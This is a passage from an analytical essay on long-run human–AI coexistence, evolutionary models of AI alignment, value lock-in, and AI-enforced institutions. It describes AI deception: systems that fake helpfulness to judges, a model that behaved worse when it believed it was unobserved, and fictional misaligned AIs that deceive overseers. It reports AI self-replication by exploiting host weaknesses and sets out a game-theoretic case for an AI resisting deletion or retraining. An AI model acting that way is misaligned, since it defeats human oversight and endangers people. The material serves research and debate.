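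In another run, there was only one failure in the first generation. AI multiplied faster, and its harmful activity began to shrink the human population before the aligned share reached 0.32. With fewer people to offer help, alignment became less worthwhile, and the human population declined towards zero. Luck alone can decide the outcome. Humans won within ten generations in 52 per cent of the runs, but that figure depends on the chosen settings and isn't a forecast.

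The danger in these runs looks like a transition risk. Luck matters for several generations, and then the winning side's advantage reinforces itself. But this happens partly because self-repair capacity stays fixed while human help can grow without limit. If engineers kept improving self-repair, it could overtake human help again and the danger could return.

Failures are good for humanity in these simulations because they slow AI down and don't directly harm people. In reality, a failure would also affect the hospitals and power grids that relied on the AI systems.

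### Other models of mutualism

Biologists call a relationship that benefits two species mutualism. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more hopeful that people and AI can have one. The theory describes their relationship in three linked layers: physical, psychological and social. Both sides gain when each supplies what the other needs, conflict reduces the gains, and governance stabilises the relationship. Chakraborty proves that, under certain conditions, there is exactly one state of coexistence and the system settles into it from any starting point. In simulations, well-governed mutualism led to a high level of coexistence with almost no domination. Too little or too much governance could lead to domination, leave both sides stuck with small benefits, or restrict development too much.

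The system in Chakraborty's model always returns to coexistence, but the model takes governance as given. In Lo and Zhao's model, the people who do the governing can lose out to free riders. Chakraborty's result therefore supports the claim that coexistence can last as long as good governance does, but it doesn't show that good governance will last.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a different exchange, in which people supply computing power and AI systems design their successors. Biological mutations are mostly small and random, but an AI system could design a successor very unlike itself. Harris therefore represents AI evolution as a branching tree on which no lineage returns to an earlier design. In the long run, a design succeeds if its descendants are good at producing successful descendants of their own.

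The systems may not improve, since each could design a slightly worse successor forever. But Harris proves that the population concentrates on the most successful designs it can reach if success has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself.

Whether this is good for people depends on what they reward. If a system can gain computing power both by being useful and by fooling its human judges, selection produces systems that are good at both. Harris suggests rewarding performance on objective tasks instead of human judgement. That would help where a clear test exists, but nobody has a test for whether an AI system is good for humanity.

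Lo and Zhao find a related problem with punishing selfish systems. In one example, judges misclassify 10 per cent of systems, honest help reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, and faking help reduces it by 15 per cent. Honest help is the best strategy only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of the growth of a system judged selfish. Open selfishness is better than honest help if the penalty is lighter, and faking is better if it is heavier, because honest systems are sometimes penalised by mistake and successful fakers never are.

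A much closer form of mutualism would remove the conflict of interest. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers whether humans are heading for another major evolutionary transition, one that creates a new unit of natural selection. Animal and plant cells descend from two microbes that merged in this way. If people and their AI could reproduce only together, neither would gain much from exploiting the other. Today's AI is nowhere near this, because anyone with a model's weights can copy it whether or not its user has children.

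### Does selection outweigh design?

These evolutionary arguments matter only if natural selection strongly influences AI. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI will meet these conditions and will therefore tend to become selfish. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dogs meet them too, but meekness and obedience spread because breeders chose dogs with those traits. It matters who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems to train, release and copy. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, but add that it doesn't guarantee safety, because people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI.

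AI developers also borrow ideas from one another and sometimes redesign their systems from scratch. This makes Lo and Zhao's results harder to apply, because they require lineages to stay separate and pass on their policies for many generations. In three simulations that began with mostly aligned populations, AI typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations to get close to its long-run aligned share. With 50 AI generations per human generation, that is at least 300 years. Engineers could redesign AI many times before selection brought it close to that share.

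The slow pace could also mislead people, who could see good behaviour all their lives without learning where it would end up. In all three simulations, the average aligned share was still at least 0.87 during the first human generation, although in one it was heading for 0.20, too low for human survival.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even when people control it, because people can judge very complex systems only by their behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic faults. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or without permission by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers.

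Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also judged by behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing the underlying genetics. That is true, but a hidden fault in a dog can't destroy a civilisation. He also thinks that a deployed model has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. This seems too strong. If a company builds its next models from the ones that users rate most highly, fooling users may well help a model spread.

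Both sides agree that AI copying itself without supervision would be dangerous. Boudry supports a ban on releasing such systems, and says people will need domesticated AI to hunt down any that escape. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators also need a measurable way to tell when a system has become capable of evolving.

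For now, deliberate design probably matters much more than natural selection. Lo and Zhao's model is therefore more useful as a warning about what could happen if people gave up control over AI's reproduction. Even then, Boudry and Friederich think that superintelligent systems could plan their own evolution rather than rely on selection. A system with enough foresight could help people only for as long as it needed them, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out this kind of strategic reasoning.

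The model also assumes that the instances in a lineage act independently, so some can help people while others don't. But copies of one system might all make the same choice, and then a lineage couldn't mix the two strategies. In that case, with p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and perfect targeting, full alignment beats full selfishness only if the self-repair ratio is below about 0.006, compared with 0.204 when instances act independently.

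### Can anyone measure the numbers?

Nobody has good estimates of the quantities in the formula. The failures in the model are far worse than ordinary outages, because they destroy every instance that nobody restores, and there are no records of such events to use in estimating p. The cost of helping people depends on what counts as help. Both p and c also depend on how a generation is defined, because they are measured per cycle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes a similar problem with the gap between AI's capabilities and people's control over it, because neither has an agreed measure.

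To see how much the assumptions matter, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration. They assumed AI could not repair itself and people offered no ordinary rewards. The aligned share was high enough for human survival in only 2.4 per cent of the combinations. With ranges that made failures more frequent, targeting more accurate, help less burdensome to provide and the required share lower, the figure rose to 99.7 per cent. Under the original ranges, adding an ordinary reward of 20 per cent raised the figure to 36.4 per cent.

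Lo and Zhao say that these percentages are not probabilities of survival, and a range from almost never to almost always can't support a forecast. The exercise is more useful for comparing policies, and it suggests that people shouldn't rely on AI's need for human rescue after failures as its only reason to help them.

### Does the model assume its own conclusion?

The formula for f* describes only how AI lineages grow. To find out whether people survive, Lo and Zhao add an equation for human population growth:

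human growth = growth without AI + AI's influence × [f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm].

Here f is the aligned share, and AI's influence increases with the number of AI instances per person. The benefit comes from aligned activity and the harm from self-directed activity. Lo and Zhao assume both are above zero and don't derive either from an account of how AI would affect food, work or anything else people need.

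Much of the extinction result therefore follows from the model's assumptions. In the model, self-directed AI harms people by assumption, and AI's influence grows as it outnumbers them, so too little alignment eventually shrinks the human population. Without that assumed harm, people would survive even with no alignment. A lineage that spent all its earnings on copying itself might compete with people for electricity, but the equation alone gives no reason to think it would kill anyone.

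The required share of 0.10 also depends on a strong assumption. If AI's influence can grow without limit, the required share is harm/(benefit + harm), so a share of 0.10 is enough only if a unit of aligned activity does nine times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm. If the good and harm were equal, people would need an aligned share of 0.50. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, help after failures can never produce an aligned share above 0.20, however accurately it is targeted.

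Population growth is also a poor measure of how well people are doing. Many rich countries have birth rates too low to keep their populations steady, and few people would call that a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. A growing population could still have no say in how AI governs the world, so humans could be disempowered even in the model runs where they win.

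## Could values and institutions be fixed for millions of years?

In Lo and Zhao's model, selection determines how people and AI end up, without anyone planning the result. A government with very capable AI might try to plan it by writing rules for how people and AI should live together, then building AI systems that could enforce them for as long as Earth is habitable. Depending on the rules, this could make coexistence with superintelligence safe for a very long time or make a bad arrangement almost impossible to escape.

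The fullest argument that someone could do this is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. By their definition, an important feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a particular time if:

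- before that time, it is notably uncertain how the feature will turn out in the end, and
- after it, the uncertainty is much smaller, because far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial chance.

The probabilities are those an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. The main concern is the lock-in of values across a whole civilisation, after which every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller set than before and is very unlikely to adopt any others.

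A locked-in feature can still change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill gives the example of the United States or China coming to dominate the world after aligned superintelligence arrives. The winner's system of government might change greatly over the centuries, but that country's victory would still have narrowed the range of likely futures. He sees no sharp line between lock-in and weaker kinds of lasting influence.

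An older definition, from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, says that lock-in makes key aspects of a civilisation almost impossible to change. If developers built AI officials that had the power to repeal a law but would never want to, Finnveden and his co-authors would call the law locked in. Under Ord's definition, it would depend on whether the officials count as able to change the law. Finnveden and his co-authors admit that their own definition has the drawback of treating a ruler who rashly makes a first guess permanent in the same way as a thoughtful society that has largely made up its mind but would still listen to a good argument.

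### How an institution could outlast its makers

Finnveden and his co-authors make three claims about a world with AGI:

- **Storage.** People could preserve detailed descriptions of their values far into the future without losing any information.
- **Execution.** With enough investment, they could build AI-based institutions that would very probably pursue those values faithfully until something outside stopped them or the values themselves called for a stop.
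- **Defence.** If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

These are claims about what is feasible, and they leave open whether anyone would want to do it.

Storage is the easiest part of keeping values fixed. A stored AI system could answer new questions. Writing preserves too little of its writers' thinking for that, so nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would think of a dilemma created by modern technology. Engineers can protect the stored data by keeping several copies and trusting the majority. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of a fault in a given bit (a single 0 or 1). With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong in a given year is about 0.03 per cent. With eleven, it is about one in two billion.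 If an institution compared eleven copies every year and repaired any that disagreed, its chance of losing that bit within a million years would be about one in 2,300. With 21 copies, the chance would be about one in 30 billion.

More efficient codes need far less extra space. The same approach works for calculations, because several machines can perform each step and pass on the most common answer. A calculation with w steps then takes a number of steps proportional to w log w, which is manageable even when w is huge. All this assumes that the faults are independent. A meteorite that hits a data centre damages every copy inside it, so the copies have to be far apart.

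However, error correction protects only against damage. An undamaged AI system can still change its aims after learning something new. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to prevent this. For short tasks, an institution could keep resetting its AI systems to a thoroughly tested state. Longer tasks require a system to remember what it has learned, so other systems that know less about the task would supervise it and block anything catastrophic. For an important decision, the institution could start several copies of the original system, give each the facts and arguments in a different order, let them discuss the question and take a majority vote.

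Voting works well against random drift. If each of 21 copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of drifting to the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong about once in 740,000 decisions. But if a misleading argument has a 10 per cent chance of persuading all the copies at once, the majority is wrong once in ten decisions, however many copies there are. To catch such errors, the institution could show the original system a summary of how the better-informed copies had reasoned. If the original system judged that the copies had broken a rule it never wanted broken, the institution could reset them.

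Finally, the institution has to survive. Local disasters would destroy only some of the copies, and AI could run on nuclear power through years of darkness after an asteroid impact, though the people it governed might starve. Against human opponents, the institution could in principle assign a loyal AI to watch each person on Earth. Finnveden and colleagues think it could probably do much less, perhaps only stopping people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. They are less sure about hacking, which might be more dangerous in a world where one institution controls so much.

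They consider the arguments for storage and defence solid but are less certain about execution. They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and discovery altogether. Leaving aside contact with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

All this is easier because the institution needs only human-level AI. A tester that is at least as capable as the system it tests can spot any clue that would give the test away. To keep that advantage, though, the institution might have to ban anything more capable, and it would then be preventing superintelligence rather than living with it. If it did build superintelligent systems, it might test each new one with many copies of slightly weaker systems. It would then face the same series of risky handovers that the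 transition argument describes.

Finnveden and colleagues also suggested directly altering a system's beliefs to see what it would do if it were sure that nobody was testing it. Researchers have since done this to an Anthropic model, and it behaved worse, which is a reason for caution about whether AI systems would carry out fixed values faithfully.

### Constitutions, treaties and people who never die

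MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use AI to preserve a constitution. The power would train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, and design every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult that AI in unclear cases. It would also store copies of the AI in many places and reload the original from time to time to check that the working versions hadn't drifted. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

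Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police systems were loyal to the treaty. This would solve the old problem of countries signing treaties while they are weak and breaking them once they are strong. Both sides might prefer such a treaty to a war even if the treaty didn't last forever.

AI 2027, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, shows how this could work and how it could go wrong. In one ending, the United States and China build up arsenals, then agree to replace their superintelligent systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose goal is supposed to be helping both countries flourish. In the scenario, neither side is likely to cheat during the changeover, because a side that broke the agreement when the replacement was 30 per cent complete would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure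 that already obeyed the treaty, as well as all of its rival's. Once most of the hardware had changed over, each country's own machines would search for its hidden data centres.

But the systems that design Consensus-1 are misaligned. They negotiate a real compromise between their own aims, and humans mistake it for a compromise between the two countries. Diseases disappear, poverty ends, and confidence in the AI grows every week until mid-2030, when Consensus-1 kills almost everyone. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence that this would happen, but it illustrates that people can verify that both sides are running the same system without knowing the system's goals. An AI-enforced treaty can therefore make use of a solution to alignment, but can't replace one.

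MacAskill's other mechanisms involve changes to the people in power. Death has always limited how long one person can rule. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, copies of him might have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and they might still be there. Rulers who did die could choose their successors' values. A permanent dictatorship might look relaxed, because a dictator wouldn't need to spy on citizens who were designed to be content. The power to design people could also do harm in a democracy. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works that way too, parents who designed their children to share their morals could end it.

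People might also redesign themselves. A religious zealot could choose to be incapable of doubt, and a party loyalist could choose never to prefer another party. In a society that punished doubt severely enough, ordinary people might do the same to prove they were trustworthy.

A ruler wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, and then uses the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". So the point of no return could come well before anyone knows how to build an institution that lasts a million years, and it might look like an ordinary emergency measure.

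He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or AI taking over. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in value. The fall is "expected" in the sense of an average, since some events would settle nearly everything and others almost nothing. A one-in-three chance that this century settles the matter completely, with a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing, would give the same figure as a certain but partial narrowing. Because variance is measured in squared units, a fall of a third lowers the standard deviation, a more direct measure of how far the possible futures are from the average, by only about 18 per cent.

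MacAskill presents the estimate as his own view and doesn't calculate it from a model. Even if he is right, two-thirds of the variance will be left for later centuries.

### How long past states lasted

History suggests that permanent institutions are hard to build. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) examined 168 empires from the past five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, and half lasted less than about 210. The data fit a constant hazard rate, meaning that an empire that had lasted five centuries was as likely to end in the next year as a new one.

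In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) applied the methods used to study death in living things to hundreds of premodern states. They found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. Because the risk levelled off, a few states lasted much longer than the rest. In humans, by comparison, the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

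The two studies disagree about young states, perhaps partly because they count different things. In Ciliberti's data, the Roman and Byzantine empires are a single empire, but every Chinese dynasty is a separate one. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) notes that the "termination" of a state can mean anything from a new ruling elite to a full collapse with heavy loss of population. Kemp (2024), one of Scheffer's co-authors, acknowledges that it took a lot of interpretation to decide what counted as a state and when it began and ended.

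But neither study found that states become safer with age. At Ciliberti's average collapse rate of about 0.34 per cent a year, an empire has a 3.5 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 400 trillion of lasting ten thousand. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need an annual risk of collapse nearly 5,000 times lower. Age alone has never produced a reduction like that, so it would have to come from removing the causes of collapse.

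AI would make some of those causes much easier to remove than others:

| Why states ended or changed | What AI might do about it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders died and new generations had new views | AI officials would not age, and new medicine might stop people from ageing | Immortal people and AI systems could still change their minds |
| Soldiers or officials turned against the rulers | Developers could build loyal replacements | One fault or hack could affect every copy |
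| Drought, earthquakes and other disasters | AI could predict them better and store what it needed in many places | The institution might survive while its people didn't |
| Inequality and rivalry within the elite | Greater wealth could ease shortages, and loyal AI could put down revolts | The grievances could remain, with no way to force a change |
| New inventions favoured new values | A dominant power could control them, or inventors could run out of major discoveries | Someone might build more capable AI |
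| Other states invaded | A world government or an enforceable treaty could prevent war | Rivals would have powerful AI too |

Researchers disagree about how much the ageing of leaders matters. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

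Replacing human officials might make a bigger difference. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation in which neighbours annexed about 70 per cent of states and the rest collapsed from within, when too many people were competing for too few elite positions. The largest empires all collapsed from within, because they had few rivals strong enough to invade them. A world government would have no neighbours, so these empires are probably the closest comparison.

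*Political science meets physical science* cites research by Levitsky and Way on autocracies born in revolution, which have been unusually good at avoiding internal collapse. They attribute this durability to a united elite that has eliminated every rival group. AI officials could be more united than any revolutionary party, and nobody would have to persuade them to stay loyal. Unfortunately, the precedent also shows that stability can involve eliminating rivals.

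Tim Lenton, another of Scheffer's co-authors, points out that a few societies survived their crises and far outlasted the rest, but only by remaking themselves. A state's ideas can also outlive it, or change completely while it survives, so the lifespans of states are only indirect evidence of how long values can last.

### Would competition keep things changing?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that immortal AI would bring stable values. Cities, firms and nations have no fixed lifespan, but their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but it "consistently rots". He also thinks immortality would not end competition, since it is easy to imagine many immortals competing. Lock-in would require one power to take over the world and keep its own values stable. Hanson thinks MacAskill offers only one scenario for such a takeover,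 in which a single AI system improves so fast that it overtakes everyone else combined, and Hanson is sceptical of it. He adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would meet aliens in roughly a billion years.

The point about aliens matters little to anyone worried about the next million years. The comparison with firms is also weaker than it looks, because an AI institution could in effect restore its founders to the state they were in when they founded it, while a firm can't do that and has to keep hiring new people.

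Software is a better comparison. Old programs often stop working because the systems they depend on have changed, even though their code has not. A perfectly preserved AI judge from 2040 would have the same problem in the year 50,000. It would need to learn an enormous amount before it could rule sensibly, and that learning might change its values.

Hanson wrote about takeover in 2022, before there was evidence that AI was speeding up AI research at the leading companies. A twofold speedup is still far from one system overtaking the world, but MacAskill's argument doesn't depend on that happening. A country or alliance could become dominant through a small lead that kept growing, and treaties could lock in values and institutions without any dominant power.

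In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the two weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. Like Finnveden and colleagues, he expects technology to weaken most of the forces that have kept societies changing, including death, the turnover of generations, natural disasters and rulers' limited knowledge of what their subjects are doing. He adds that societies also change because governments keep trying to make life better, and if there were little left to improve, more governments might be content to keep things as they were.

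Competition between societies is the exception, because rivals could still attack one another however advanced they became. Karnofsky suggests three ways it might end anyway. The first country to automate science could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries. The great powers could divide up the galaxy under an enforceable agreement. Or space settlements might be so easy to defend that nobody would bother attacking them. He doesn't claim to know whether any of these will happen.

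Competition wouldn't necessarily keep the future open either. Karnofsky describes a world in which military rivalry gradually fills the galaxy with whichever beings work hardest and fight best. The struggle would be constant but the outcome predictable, much like Carlsmith's world of locusts. Hanson agrees that competition could eventually make one set of values the most common, so his objection is strongest against the idea that someone will deliberately choose which values last.

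Karnofsky also observes that a society open to change can still close itself in any later year, whereas one that deliberately closes itself over a few years could stay closed indefinitely. As with catastrophe, even a small yearly chance of closure would make it almost certain eventually, unless that chance fell fast enough.

### Can a system keep its values apart from what it learns?

Engineers might be able to build an AI that stores its goals separately from its knowledge, so that it could learn anything without changing what it wants. Hanson says there are many good reasons to doubt this. Finnveden and colleagues don't rely on it, because humans, the only general intelligence they can examine, seem to have their values spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If AI is similar, learning a new fact could change what it wants as well as what it believes.

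Even a cleanly separated goal has to be expressed in concepts, and the concepts can change. Suppose a constitution gives every person one vote, and an AI has to enforce it after people have learned to copy their minds. The AI has to decide whether someone who makes a million copies gets a million votes. If so, the richest person wins every election. If not, the AI has to deny the vote to a million beings who think and suffer like everyone else. The constitution doesn't cover this case. Whichever answer the AI chose, it might be applying the old value correctly or inventing a new one, and its makers wouldn't be there to say which.

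Finnveden and colleagues would put the question to many copies of the original system. If the copies still disagreed, or if their answers depended on the order of the arguments they heard, a cautious institution could pick a safe but not ideal option and then keep its AI systems away from the subject. In the extreme case, it could forbid philosophy, new technology and any other change that might raise a question it hadn't already answered.

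This would probably work, but an institution could then guarantee stability most easily by refusing to question its ideas. The institutions most likely to keep their original ideas would be the least willing to find out whether they were wrong. They also concede that institutions that did keep questioning their ideas might all end up with much the same values, perhaps because there are moral truths to discover. In that case, nobody could lock in a wide range of values without banning some kinds of inquiry.

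An institution that constantly interrogated AI systems and erased them with resets could be doing great harm if the systems have experiences that matter. Finnveden and colleagues point out that this possibility might not stop an unscrupulous institution.

### Can a rule protect the power to change it?

Some safeguards, such as a ban on building hostile superintelligence, would have to last a very long time to be useful. But a system able to enforce such a ban for a million years could also enforce a moral mistake for that long.

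MacAskill's image of summoning Madison's ghost illustrates the danger, perhaps better than he intended. Madison enslaved people, and the constitution he helped write prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. It also prohibited amending that clause before then. If these rules had had no end date and an incorruptible AI had enforced them, no majority could ever have lawfully removed the clause.

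In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He calls this the "lock-in paradox." He wants humanity to spend a long, safe period, perhaps many centuries, working out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. Hanson worries that a central power strong enough to protect centuries of reflection and limit competition would also be strong enough to stop the reflection and impose its own answer. His worry is reasonable, since MacAskill's own "escape velocity" scenario begins with a government that secures its power for a limited time.

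Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. AI guards would stop coups and invasions but let people change the law by voting. These aims are compatible because a government that is able to defeat a revolution can still respect elections.

It is hard to decide whether voters should be able to change the rule for changing the rules. If they can, they can vote to abolish voting, and that decision may be irreversible. If each generation had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of it happening within a hundred generations would be 63 per cent. But if nobody can change the rule, any mistake in it is permanent, including a mistake about who counts as a voter. The problem of copied minds shows how easily people could make such a mistake without noticing.

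A compromise is to allow such changes but make them slow. A constitution might let people abolish voting only if three successive generations approved. If each generation had an independent 1 per cent chance of approving, the chance of all three approving would be one in a million. But this rule would also obstruct good changes. A reform with a 60 per cent chance of passing each vote would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing all three. And the votes wouldn't be independent, because a generation that approved a bad idea would probably teach it to its children.

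A legal right to revise a constitution also doesn't ensure that people would use it. Citizens who had been designed to admire their constitution could vote freely on it every year and never change it. By Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, the constitution would be locked in even though voters could repeal it. Keeping revision possible in practice would require people who sometimes disagree, some protection against designing them not to, and sources of information that the institution doesn't control. If everyone consulted the same few AI advisers, their opinions might become more alike without anyone having planned it.

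Someone would then have to judge whether a vote had been free. If the AI guards were the judges, they could cancel any result they disliked by declaring that the voters had been manipulated. If they accepted every result, a skilled manipulator could use a single election to take permanent control. People could reduce the problem by giving the guards a short list of things to prevent, such as permanently taking away anyone's vote, and leaving everything else to ordinary politics. The guards would still have to interpret the list and accept correction if people thought they had misinterpreted it.

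Keeping the power to revise would also be risky, because if people could always repeal the ban on hostile superintelligence, they might do so by mistake in any century. They could avoid that mistake forever only if its probability shrank fast enough from one century to the next. That could happen without a lock if each generation understood better than the last why the ban existed. A lock would reduce the risk sooner, but nobody could lift the ban if it turned out to be a mistake.

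## Proposed long-run arrangements between humans and superintelligent systems

The best-known set of options for long-run arrangements between people and superintelligent systems comes from the physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*, which describes twelve possible futures. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a sentence or two, and a summary of the book on the website Innovation Vista groups them into coexistence, prevention and extinction.

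People and superintelligence coexist in five of the futures. A "benevolent dictator" runs society under strict rules that most people approve of. A "protector god" helps people so discreetly that many doubt it exists. A "zookeeper" keeps some people alive, who feel like zoo animals. An "enslaved god" produces wealth and technology for the humans who confine it. In a "libertarian utopia", property rights keep the peace among superintelligences, ordinary humans, cyborgs (people with machine parts) and uploads (minds that run on computers).

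In four more futures, something prevents superintelligence or limits it to a single system. A "gatekeeper" is a superintelligence whose only purpose is to stop anyone from building another. A surveillance state could ban the research, people could return to a pre-technological way of life, or a society without private property might have no incentive to build superintelligence. In the remaining three futures, humanity dies out because AI kills everyone, AI replaces people as their respected descendants, or people destroy themselves before superintelligence is built.

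None of this shows how likely any of the futures is. Detail makes a story easier to believe, but each added detail is one more thing that could be wrong, as with Bernard's 18 premises.

Scenarios are useful for finding out what an arrangement would need to last, and whether those needs conflict. In the protector god scenario, the superintelligence hides so that people go on feeling in control of their lives. A society could not openly choose this arrangement and then live under it unless everyone agreed to forget the choice. Anyone who thinks people should knowingly consent to the arrangement they live under can therefore rule it out without knowing anything about the technology.

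### Six arrangements and four questions

Most current proposals are versions of six arrangements, some of which combine several of Tegmark's futures. The table assumes each arrangement has been set up roughly as its supporters intend.

| Arrangement | What keeps it going | What could end it | What humans still decide | Can they leave it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guardian system | Its own aims, and its power over any rival | Value drift, or a fault in every copy | Whatever the guardian leaves to them | Only if the guardian lets them |
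| Obedient systems under human direction | Control of the systems, or their willingness to obey | A coup, a theft, or a stronger system that doesn't obey | Everything, though perhaps only a few humans do the deciding | Yes, if those in charge agree and people can still manage without AI |
| Several AI systems that check one another | No system or alliance is strong enough to win | One system pulls ahead, or they all make a deal | Whatever the systems have no reason to take | Only with help from some of the systems |
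| Legal rights and trade | Gains from trade, and the cost of fighting | People have nothing left to sell, or one side expects an attack | Their own lives and property, and at first the law | Early on, but less easily as AI systems grow richer |
| Merging humans with machines | Merged people keep up with pure AI | The machine part outgrows the human part | A great deal if they merge, perhaps little if they don't | Some could remove an implant, but an upload may have no body to return to |
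| Not building superintelligence | Enforcement, or a lack of interest | One secret project | Nearly everything except whether to build it | Yes, but they may be unable to return |

The last column is especially important to anyone unsure which arrangement is best. People who haven't built superintelligence can still try any of the other five arrangements. Giving up superintelligence after building it is much harder, because someone powerful may want to keep it.

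### A guardian or a servant

A guardian has to be strong enough to stop every rival and still willing to stand down when people ask. One system could have both qualities, and Yudkowsky designed his starting process to replace itself in much this way. But somebody has to have the authority to dismiss the guardian. If one official can do so, a blackmailer could quickly end humanity's protection by coercing that official. If dismissal takes the votes of 90 per cent of adults, the guardian will probably stay whatever it does, especially if people get most of their information from it.

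A guardian with a narrower job is less frightening. Tegmark's gatekeeper interferes as little as it can, so people could run their own governments and settle most of their own disputes. An AI that only enforced a constitution or a treaty would also be a limited guardian. The gatekeeper's drawback is that it permanently stalls technological progress, including progress that might have led to a better gatekeeper.

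At a July 2025 workshop on what stable societies might look like after human-level AI, Richard Ngo argued that future beings will differ greatly in power and intelligence, according to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*. He thinks people should therefore aim for healthy unequal relationships, like the one between parent and child. David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised the workshop, and Schaeffer (2025) describes it in a set of notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*.

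Ngo's comparison of a superintelligent guardian to a parent is appealing because parents often treat children well without needing anything from them, but good parents also help their children grow up. Ordinary humans might never catch up with a superintelligent guardian, in which case they would remain in the position of children permanently. The comparison supports having a guardian much better if the guardian also helps people become able to do without it.

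Obedient systems leave humans in charge, but perhaps very few of them. Governments have always needed many people to work and fight for them, which has given ordinary citizens some bargaining power, but a ruler with obedient superintelligence would need hardly anyone. Morgan MacInnes, drawing on work with Allan Dafoe, told the workshop that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell replied that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium in which they maintain their citizens' welfare. That is encouraging for a world with two great powers, but they may not end up in that equilibrium, and there have been more than two states for most of history.

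### Why humans and AI might attack each other

An arrangement in which AI serves people depends on its makers having given it the right aims. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider what happens if the makers failed to do so. They imagine AI systems that can plan, have goals that conflict with people's, and might win or lose a fight with humans.

Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company whose system shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The system can't pursue its goals if the company deletes or retrains it, so it has a reason to resist, and the police and the army would probably take the company's side. Each side therefore has a reason to disable the other permanently. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

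| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans leave it alone, AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. So AI does better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both attack and end up with 1,000, although both could have had 3,000 by staying peaceful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which sensible choices by each side produce a result that is bad for both. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to destroy it.

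Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar confrontation in which peace can be stable if the AI expects to gain less by fighting than by cooperating with humans who trust it. Otherwise, only conflict is stable. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

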